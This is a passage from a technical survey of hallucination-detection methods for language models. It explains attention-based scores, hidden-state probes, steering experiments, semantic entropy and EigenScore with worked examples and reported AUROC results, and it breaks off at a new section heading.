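Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on 100 context tokens and 0.4 on 10 new ones. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the context and 0.04 for the new tokens, so the ratio of the context average to the sum of both averages is 0.13. If the context's share of attention rises to 0.8, the averages become 0.008 and 0.02, and the ratio rises to 0.29.

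LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text, and a logistic regression converts the averages into the probability that the stretch is faithful. To get labels for training the regression, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of 1,000 summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about documents. On 70 summaries that people also checked, 97% of GPT-4o's judgements agreed with theirs.

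The detector was compared with a classifier trained on hidden states from layer 28. One test used predefined stretches of text, each labeled as a whole as faithful or unsupported. The other used fixed windows of eight tokens, which is more realistic because a user doesn't know where an error begins. The table gives the AUROC on the training task and on the other task.

| Detector and training task | Marked, same task | Marked, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
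|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

With windows, the lookback ratios did much worse than the hidden states on the training task but better on the new one. Still, an AUROC of 0.66 is well below the results on marked stretches.

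A detector trained on one model's ratios could also be used on another model. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has 1,600 heads, more than the smaller model, so the researchers fitted a linear map from its ratios to the smaller model's. On windows of text, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.62, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for one trained on the larger model.

A weak detector can still help a model choose among continuations. Chuang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write news summaries by generating eight candidates for each eight-token chunk and keeping the one with the best lookback score. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. Selecting candidates with the hidden-state classifiers brought no improvement.

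*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, a 2025 study of trained uncertainty detectors, also found that attention features transferred better than hidden states. When tested on a subject area left out of their training data, detectors using any feature set that included hidden states did substantially worse than those using attention-based features.

### Copying and stored knowledge

The lookback ratio measures attention to the context, but a model can attend to a document and still write something from its training. *ReDeEP* (2024) tries to separate the influence of the document from that of training in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

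The method relies on the different roles of two parts of a transformer. Some attention heads, termed *copying heads* in the study, carry information from the documents to the answer. Some feed-forward networks, which follow attention in each layer, supply knowledge stored during training. Both add their outputs to the *residual stream*, the running sum of vectors that passes from layer to layer.

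ReDeEP measures how well the copying heads use the documents and how much stored knowledge the selected feed-forward layers add. It combines the two measures by regression to estimate the risk of hallucination, which rises with the stored knowledge added and falls with the use of the documents. In support of this, the study found that when the model had the true answer, the copying heads used the documents more accurately and the feed-forward layers added less stored knowledge than when it hallucinated. A companion method tries to prevent hallucinations by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers.

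However, a model can use stored knowledge to correctly add a fact that the documents leave out, and a retrieved document can be false. Like source contribution in translation, the score measures where an answer came from, which is only indirect evidence of whether it is true.

### Attention to the previous token

For questions that come without documents, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, instead found a signal in the attention that a token gives to the token just before it. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model mentioned a falcon. One attention head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a lot of weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

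Most heads show no such drop, and averaging over them hides it. The researchers' method, RAUQ, therefore picks one head in each layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token. This choice requires no labels. RAUQ then computes a confidence for each token from its probability, the attention weight $a_i$ of the chosen head and the confidence of the previous token:

$$c_i=\alpha\,p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

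The first token's confidence is its probability, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\alpha=0.5$, suppose the first token has a confidence of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.8. If the attention weight on the first token is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence is only 0.45, although the token is just as probable. Low confidence also carries over to later tokens, which might otherwise look certain because they follow naturally from a mistake.

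To score a whole answer, RAUQ averages $-\log c_i$ over the tokens in each layer and takes the highest average among the layers it uses. It needs no extra samples and adds less than 1% to the computation. In tests with nine language models on 12 datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation, it outperformed 15 other scores overall. The same drop in attention appeared in every model tested, and also in Llama's summaries and translations, although the layer and head could differ. RAUQ therefore has broader support than the attention detectors designed for one translation system, though much of its score still comes from token probability.

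Researchers have also returned to attention entropy as a signal of reasoning errors. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tracked it while models solved mathematics problems. They found that sudden increases in the middle layers tended to accompany failed reasoning. Their label-free score had an AUROC up to 0.076 higher than scores based on output probabilities. They tested only two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

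### Attention sinks

Other recent detectors use the whole attention pattern. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, includes methods that measure differences between attention patterns and methods that treat the tokens as a network linked by attention weights. One network method summarises the network by its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how its parts connect. *HalluZig* (2026) instead tracks how the network changes from layer to layer.

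Many of these methods may be detecting *attention sinks*, the few tokens that often receive a large share of a language model's attention. NLLB's end-of-sentence token is one example, and the marker at the start of the prompt is a common sink in other models. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) traces attention back from an answer to find the tokens that it depends on, and sets the weight on the start marker to zero so that it doesn't outweigh the others.

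Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, train a classifier on measures of how much attention the sinks receive. They also show mathematically that several earlier attention-based scores depend on the sinks. They associate strong sinks with a shift from using the input to relying on patterns from training.

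The classifier's inputs come only from attention weights, but it relies most on sinks with large *value vectors*, the transformed vectors that a head adds up. Such a sink can change the output considerably, whereas one with a tiny value vector, like NLLB's end-of-sentence token, mostly absorbs attention that has no other use.

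## Classifiers trained on hidden states

Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on, while a hidden state holds the combined result of attention and all other computation up to a given layer. A probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples how hidden states differ between right and wrong answers.

### How to build a probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, built probes for three Qwen3 models by a fairly typical procedure:

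1. The model answers questions with known answers. From the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they took 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing.
2. Software labels each answer. An answer to a trivia question counts as right if it contains the reference answer.
3. The researchers choose which hidden state to read. They used the second-last token, where the model has processed the answer, and the layer that did best on the validation questions.
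4. They fit a logistic regression to the training answers.
5. The fitted probe scores new answers, which need no labels.

With the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ for token *t* at layer *l*, the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong is

$$p(\text{wrong})=\sigma(w\cdot h_{l,t}+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and fitting means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.5 and 0.2, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.3 would give 0.5 for the expression in brackets and an estimate of 0.62. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training examples almost perfectly by coincidence. *Regularisation* reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss.

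Test labels can leak into a probe in several ways. For example, if a model answers each question ten times and the answers are split at random between training and test sets, the probe trains on answers to the test questions and can learn which questions are hard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions, not the hidden states, into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. The leak isn't always large, and in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of errors planted in multi-step problems, holding out whole problems changed the best AUROC by at most 0.003.

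Using the test answers to choose the layer, regularisation strength or threshold is another leak. Even with a clean split, the labelling rule can distort the results. If the rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, an answer that lists five names, one of them correct, counts as right. A probe could learn to favour such answers, and this would raise its measured accuracy because the test labels follow the same rule.

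Probes tend to detect errors best from the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, but they can also use the last state before the answer begins. This could warn of a likely error before the model writes anything. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared that position with the first few tokens of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.60 four tokens in. Only one of the seven models showed an early advantage that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

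### SAPLMA

Later studies treat SAPLMA, the classifier from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), as the starting point for hidden-state error detectors. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with another element's atomic number. They ran each statement through a language model, and SAPLMA, a small neural network with three hidden layers, used the hidden state of the final token to classify the statement as true or false.

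The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 54% when the same classifier used vectors from BERT, an older language model, or when OPT was given a few examples and asked directly. With Llama-2, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities.

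To check whether the classifier was memorising its training examples, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. The classifier could then fit only 62.5% of the examples, compared with 86% with the real labels, so the real labels must follow some pattern in the hidden states.

All of these were *supplied answers*, written by someone else and fed to the model. For a second test, three people used the web to check 245 statements that OPT had written. The classifier for the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76. Its accuracy at the default threshold was only 64%, because it rated most of the plausible statements as true. Using 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

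The 28th layer was now the best, whereas the 20th had been best for supplied statements. If the researchers had fixed the 20th layer in advance, the AUROC would have been 0.72 and the accuracy with the adjusted threshold 66%. Picking the layer after seeing the results therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.04.

### A shift between two averages

SAPLMA uses a neural network, and many later detectors are more elaborate. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether this complexity is necessary. They fed right and wrong supplied answers to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. For each combination of model and dataset, they computed the average hidden state of the right answers, $\mu_0$, and of the wrong answers, $\mu_1$. The difference is the *mean shift*:

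$$\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

They then varied how much of the hidden state the classifier could use. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Mean-shift direction plus four others | 0.891 |
| Mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
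| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

The rest of the hidden state is useless alone, yet adding it to the mean-shift direction raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952. A hidden state with only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that $x_1$ averages 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, while $x_2$ averages 0 for both. Around these averages, both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The mean shift is (1, 0), so its direction is the $x_1$ axis.

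Scoring answers by $x_1$ alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, and by $x_2$ alone, 0.5. But the two numbers share most of their variation, so subtracting $0.8x_2$ from $x_1$ removes much of the noise in $x_1$. With the score $x_1-0.8x_2$, the averages for right and wrong answers still differ by 1, but the standard deviation drops to 0.6 and the AUROC rises to 0.88. For example, a right answer at (1.5, 1.6) looks wrong by $x_1$ alone, but its combined score is 0.22, which is much closer to the average for right answers than to the average for wrong ones.

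In general, if both groups vary in the same way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear weights are

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

With about 4,000 dimensions, $\Sigma$ contains millions of values, which are hard to estimate from a few thousand answers. A method that uses a simplified estimate of $\Sigma$ reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between the single direction and regularised logistic regression. Most of the advantage of the full hidden state therefore comes from cancelling noise.

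The figure of 0.499 is weaker evidence for the mean-shift account than it seems, because removing the difference between two groups' averages leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to separate them by, whatever the labels mean. Two other results support the account more strongly. The right and wrong answers varied in nearly the same way around their averages, and a neural network using the same layer differed from logistic regression by at most 0.002 AUROC.

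Answer length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61, so it explains little of the signal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the supplied right and wrong answers could contribute.

They limit their claim to supplied answers because of a test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. A probe on supplied answers reached 0.943, but the mean-shift direction from those answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own. The mean shifts for supplied and generated answers were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.095. Training on supplied text sometimes transfers better, and SAPLMA reached 0.76 on OPT's own statements. Even so, an AUROC of 0.95 on supplied answers is weak evidence of how well a probe will find a model's own errors.

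### Changes across layers and tokens

An ordinary probe reads one token at one layer and ignores how the model arrived there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, instead measure what drives the change in the hidden state at each layer. If $x_i^l$ is the state of token *i* after layer *l*, the change is

$$\Delta x_i^l=x_i^l-x_i^{l-1}$$

They compute how far this change points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert the results into shares that sum to one. The *ICR score* measures how much these shares differ from the average attention pattern, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If attention to three tokens is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is about 0.007 when the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.25 when they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A low score suggests that attention drove the change, and a high score suggests that the feed-forward network added stored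 knowledge.

ICR Probe averages over tokens to get one number per layer, then uses a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters to turn these numbers into an error estimate. It beat SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA did better on TriviaQA for two of the models.

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents *SIVR*, which measures how much a token's hidden states vary across layers. One of its measures is the *circular variance*, which depends only on the states' directions. To compute this, SIVR rescales each layer's state to length 1, averages the rescaled states, and subtracts the length of the average vector from 1. Two states that point the same way give 0, two at right angles give 0.29, and two that point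 in opposite directions give 1. SIVR also measures overall spread and the entropy of the output distribution, and a small transformer reads all three values for every token in order. In a false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the overall spread rose sharply at "Portugal", a rise that averaging over the sentence would hide.

SIVR's average AUROC over seven datasets was 0.74 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for SAPLMA. SIVR uses the spread across layers, information from every token, and the output entropy, and any of these could explain its lead.

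SAPLMA also understates how well simple probes can perform. In Lee and colleagues' study it scored 0.919, while regularised logistic regression on identical hidden states scored 0.952. None of the more complex detectors they tested did better than logistic regression. One that learns which layers to attend to scored 0.928, and one that used simplified features in the style of ICR Probe scored 0.798. Averaging five logistic regressions from neighbouring layers gave 0.954, about the same as the best single layer, and did not require test labels to choose a layer. For instruction-tuned models, stronger regularisation raised logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957, a larger gain than any change of architecture gave.

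That comparison was also unfair to ICR Probe because the method was designed for answers a model generates. Complexity, then, brings almost no benefit on supplied answers. ICR Probe and SIVR usually beat SAPLMA on generated answers, but neither team compared its method with a well-regularised logistic regression.

Mrykhin and Malykh started with a logistic regression probe on generated answers and improved it by adding a few trainable vectors to the prompt. They trained these vectors together with the probe and left the model unchanged. The method beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.868. Their baseline used only the default level of regularisation, which may account for part of the gain. Training is also slow, taking about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on school mathematics.

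### Finding invented details in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model generates it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

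Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in each answer as supported or not. Entities with insufficient evidence also counted as hallucinated. The probe gives each token *i* a probability $p_i$, but often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\left(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\right)$$

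BCE is binary cross-entropy, and the label *y* is 1 for an invented item and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers single tokens, with a weight $a_i$ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers whole entities *s* and uses only the highest token score in each. If an invented date has token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the first sum penalises the two low scores, but the second adds little loss because the highest score is 0.9. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from tokens to entities.

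Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with *LoRA* adapters, small trainable matrices added to the model's layers. The table compares both versions with the best of three uncertainty scores: token probability, entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test data | 8B, best uncertainty score | 8B, linear probe | 8B, LoRA probe | 70B, best uncertainty score | 70B, linear probe | 70B, LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
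| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. For the smaller model, the linear probe was slightly worse than entropy on TriviaQA and no better than semantic entropy on mathematics. The mathematics scores are still notable because the training data labelled only factual entities.

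The LoRA probe reads a modified model. With a penalty for changes to the 8B model's output, the text stayed close to the original model's and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

Errors in the labels limit what these results can show. When the researchers planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the system would flag about 161 wrong ones and 126 correct ones. The training and test labels come from the same system, so a probe could score higher by reproducing that system's mistakes.

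Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the best probes find about 70% of invented entities in long text. In another test, the 70B model stopped and declined to answer whenever a token score exceeded a threshold. The answers it did give were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of its correct answers.

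### Reasoning models

A wrong final answer gives little guidance on where a long chain of reasoning failed, because the label "wrong" applies equally to all the steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls a partly written solution *recoverable* if the model can still reach the right answer from it. For example, a solution with an arithmetic slip in step 3 might remain recoverable until step 8, when the model builds the rest of the solution on the wrong number.

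The study compares three kinds of training label. The first is whether the final answer is correct. The second is the share of the model's continuations from a given step that reach a correct result, so a step gets 0.7 if 7 of 10 continuations succeed. The third marks the step after which continuations fail.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which a hidden state taken before the solution begins predicted success on trivia better than chance but was less informative for mathematics. The paper therefore probed hidden states during the reasoning.

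Probes applied early in the reasoning may also mostly detect hard problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared them with a baseline that used solution length, token confidence and question difficulty. The early hidden states added little to this baseline when the answers came from different questions, but they helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is identical.

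In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a model generates a question about the problem it is solving, and a probe compares its hidden states before and after that question. The probe's *Brier score*, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, improved from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. The score may be better for the larger model simply because that model makes fewer errors. If a model is right 86% of the time, predicting 0.86 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.12.

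Probes do much better on planted errors. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* inserted wrong intermediate values into problems, and its probes had an AUROC above 0.91 even for error types missing from the training data. As with supplied answers, the wrong values came from the researchers, so these figures don't measure how well a probe detects mistakes a model makes on its own.

### Models above 8 billion parameters

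Whether probes improve with model size depends on who wrote the answers. Lee and colleagues tested 25 instruction-tuned and base models on supplied answers, and the AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.865 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes, which scored the models' own answers, show no such trend:

| Model | TriviaQA | School mathematics | Medical exams |
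|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.737 |

The probes got better on medical questions and worse on mathematics. One possible reason for the drop is that the errors a larger model still makes are harder to recognise.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, probes on a single long answer performed about as well as methods that compare many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. Probes need access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot run them on the leading closed models. The largest models tested with probes so far had 405 billion parameters.

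### What a probe detects

A high AUROC doesn't show what the probe has learned. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied what probes learn in 12 models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and answers "Columbia". The researchers zeroed all attention to "South Carolina" and "capital" up to the layer that the probe reads, then checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

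If the probe's verdict changed, the case was called *question-anchored*, because the probe relied on information that had passed from the question to the answer. If not, it was called *answer-anchored*. Blocking random words in the question had little effect.

Two further tests supported the division between question-anchored and answer-anchored cases. In the first, the question's key words were replaced with those of another question, which made correct answers wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases. In the second, the model read the answer without any question, and the probe's estimates for answer-anchored cases hardly changed. In those cases the probe must be using something in the answer itself, perhaps how plausible or familiar it looks.

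The division between question-anchored and answer-anchored cases depends partly on how the researchers defined it, because a verdict close to the threshold changes more easily than a confident one, even if both depend on the question to the same extent. But the two groups also differed in the models' knowledge of the subject. The models were more accurate on question-anchored cases, which tended to involve better-known people and places than answer-anchored cases did. Luo and colleagues used the distinction to combine specialised probes, which raised AUROC by up to 10%.

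*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe should detect guesses about obscure topics more easily than false associations that the model recalls in the same way as facts.

Tests in which one model processes another's text also suggest that a probe doesn't depend on private information about how an answer was produced. Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when they scored text by a different model. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest model tended to be the best detector of any model's errors, which would make sense if its hidden states reflect how well an answer fits the model's knowledge. Much of this information may also be available without hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li,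 Ma and Wang, 2026) reports gains of only about 0.004 and 0.039 AUROC from adding hidden states to a strong output-based detector.

### Does the signal cause the errors?

If the direction that a probe uses also causes errors, changing the hidden state along it should correct some of them. The usual test is to add a multiple of a direction *v* to the hidden state and let the model continue:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

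Lee and colleagues report that the direction has a causal effect on the model's answers. They changed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the mean shift at layer 18, using ten random directions as controls, and had the model choose among the answer options in TruthfulQA. Strengthening the shift towards wrong answers made its choices less truthful, and removing the shift made them more truthful.

Roy and colleagues tested whether they could correct wrong answers by adding the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers to a model's hidden states. They used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They added the difference in one layer, just before the answer began, at six strengths from −3 to 3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

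To improve on TruthfulQA, a model only has to change its preference among answers it can see, whereas in the trivia test it had to produce the answer itself. Steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the trivia questions correctly, so most of its errors were probably due to missing knowledge. The results in *HACK* fit this explanation, because steering reduced errors more on questions that the model had otherwise answered correctly.

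Roy and colleagues' directions were also less reliable, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73 for their best probes, compared with about 0.94 for Lee and colleagues' probe on supplied TruthfulQA answers. A correction rate of exactly zero is odd, because a change large enough to alter many answers should fix a few by luck. The intervention may have been too weak to change the answers, or so strong that it disrupted the text. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a different layer, position or strength might work. Their result rules out one simple form of steering, but the signal could still have a causal role.

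The positive result also does not show that the mean shift causes errors in ordinary writing. Lee and colleagues' direction could not detect errors in Qwen's own answers, and they tested steering on only one model and one dataset.

Steering has worked on a narrower task. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) improved counting in InternVL2-1B, a small model that processes images, by moving its hidden states from the number it would have given towards the correct one. The experiment used random directions as a control, and too large a change made the counting worse. The results show that the hidden states influence the count, but the method needs the correct number to choose the direction, so it cannot correct errors when the answer is unknown.

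Other experiments found effects that were less specific to errors. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) steered agents that sometimes tried to use web page elements that did not exist. The same steering vector had a different effect when the prompt format changed, which suggests that the vector mixed information about errors and formatting. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) identified a direction that separates plus signs from minus signs in mathematical solutions. Subtracting it in certain layers changed which sign a model wrote, but according to the study, locating an error this way doesn't mean steering can fix it.

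*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested causation by repairing the input instead of the hidden state. After the researchers removed the wrong value they had planted, the probe signalled an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%. Accuracy did not improve to match, so whatever the probe detected was probably not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

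## Hidden-state methods that need no error labels

A probe learns from answers that someone has already labeled right or wrong. Methods that do without these labels rely on an assumption, such as that wrong answers change from one attempt to the next, or that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Each method misses the errors that break its assumption. Researchers also often still use labels indirectly, to choose a layer or a threshold, or to decide whether a high score means right or wrong.

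### Grouping answers by meaning

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer on every attempt than when its answers keep changing. Fomicheva and colleagues relied on this when they scored a translation by generating several versions with dropout turned on and measuring how similar they were. Their measure compared wording, which is a poor guide for answers to questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but mean the same thing.

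*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. It reads no hidden states, but some hidden-state methods try to predict it or measure the same kind of disagreement. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with some randomness.
2. A second model checks whether pairs of answers entail each other. Two answers have the same meaning if each one, when true, makes the other true.
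3. Each answer joins an existing group with the same meaning or starts a new one.
4. If group *k* contains $n_k$ of the *N* answers, its probability is $p_k=n_k/N$, and the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times, and it answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. An entropy based on exact wording would also be 2.30 if the model phrased every answer differently, even if all ten named Canberra.

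The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigns to it instead of counting answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that both versions performed similarly. On five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy over the same samples, P(True) and a trained probe each scored about 0.69 or 0.70. Those models are now several generations old, but the method is still in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses the same grouping rule and entropy formula, but a different entailment model from some earlier implementations.

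The choice of entailment model matters because the grouping can go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and then flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply because they include different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions.

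Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero, so their method misses the error.

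Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score. In the example about Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.90. The method can identify questions on which a model is unreliable, but it can't identify the right answer.

Fitting the method requires no correctness labels, but users need them to set a cut-off for rejecting answers if they want a known error rate. The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to generate five to ten extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six samples instead of ten.

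### The spread of hidden states across answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the sampled answers through the model's own hidden states, so they don't need an entailment model. They take the hidden state of the last token of each answer in the middle layer. From every number in this vector they subtract the vector's own average, which gives $z_i$ for answer *i*. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the dot product of every pair of answers, $\Sigma_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j$. For *K* answers, the *EigenScore* is

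$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$. The constant $\alpha=0.001$ keeps them above zero. If the answers have nearly the same meaning, their vectors point in nearly the same direction. One eigenvalue is then large and the rest are tiny, which makes the score very low.

For example, if the vectors for two answers have length 1 and cosine similarity *c*, the determinant is $1-c^2$, ignoring $\alpha$. With base-10 logarithms, which match the scores Chen and colleagues report, a similarity of 0.99 gives a score of −0.85 and a similarity of 0.5 gives −0.06.

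The score misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-7B was asked who has won the most Stanley Cups and answered "the detroit red wings" every time, though the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The largest eigenvalue was 5.24 and the other nine were 0.001, so the score was (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. The model also answered "electors" every time to a question about the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. That answer is correct, but its score was also −2.63, so no threshold can separate it from the wrong one.

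Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such repeated errors by *feature clipping*. They had noticed that the second-last layer tends to contain many extreme values, and that the model was more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when there were more of them. Their method stores 3,000 recent token vectors and, for each position in the vector, clips values in the top and bottom 0.2%. This raised the AUROC of the scores they tested by at most 0.018, so most repeated errors probably remained.

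With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 on two sets of questions that came with a passage, compared with 0.75 for similarity in wording. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the average token log-probability of a single answer.

Computing EigenScore takes no labels, but choosing its settings does. The threshold in the worked examples, −1.74, is the one that best separated right from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used the middle layer in all their main tests and justified this by comparing the layers' AUROC, which requires labels. They also found that the sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, greatly affects the results, which got much worse above a temperature of 1.

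### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

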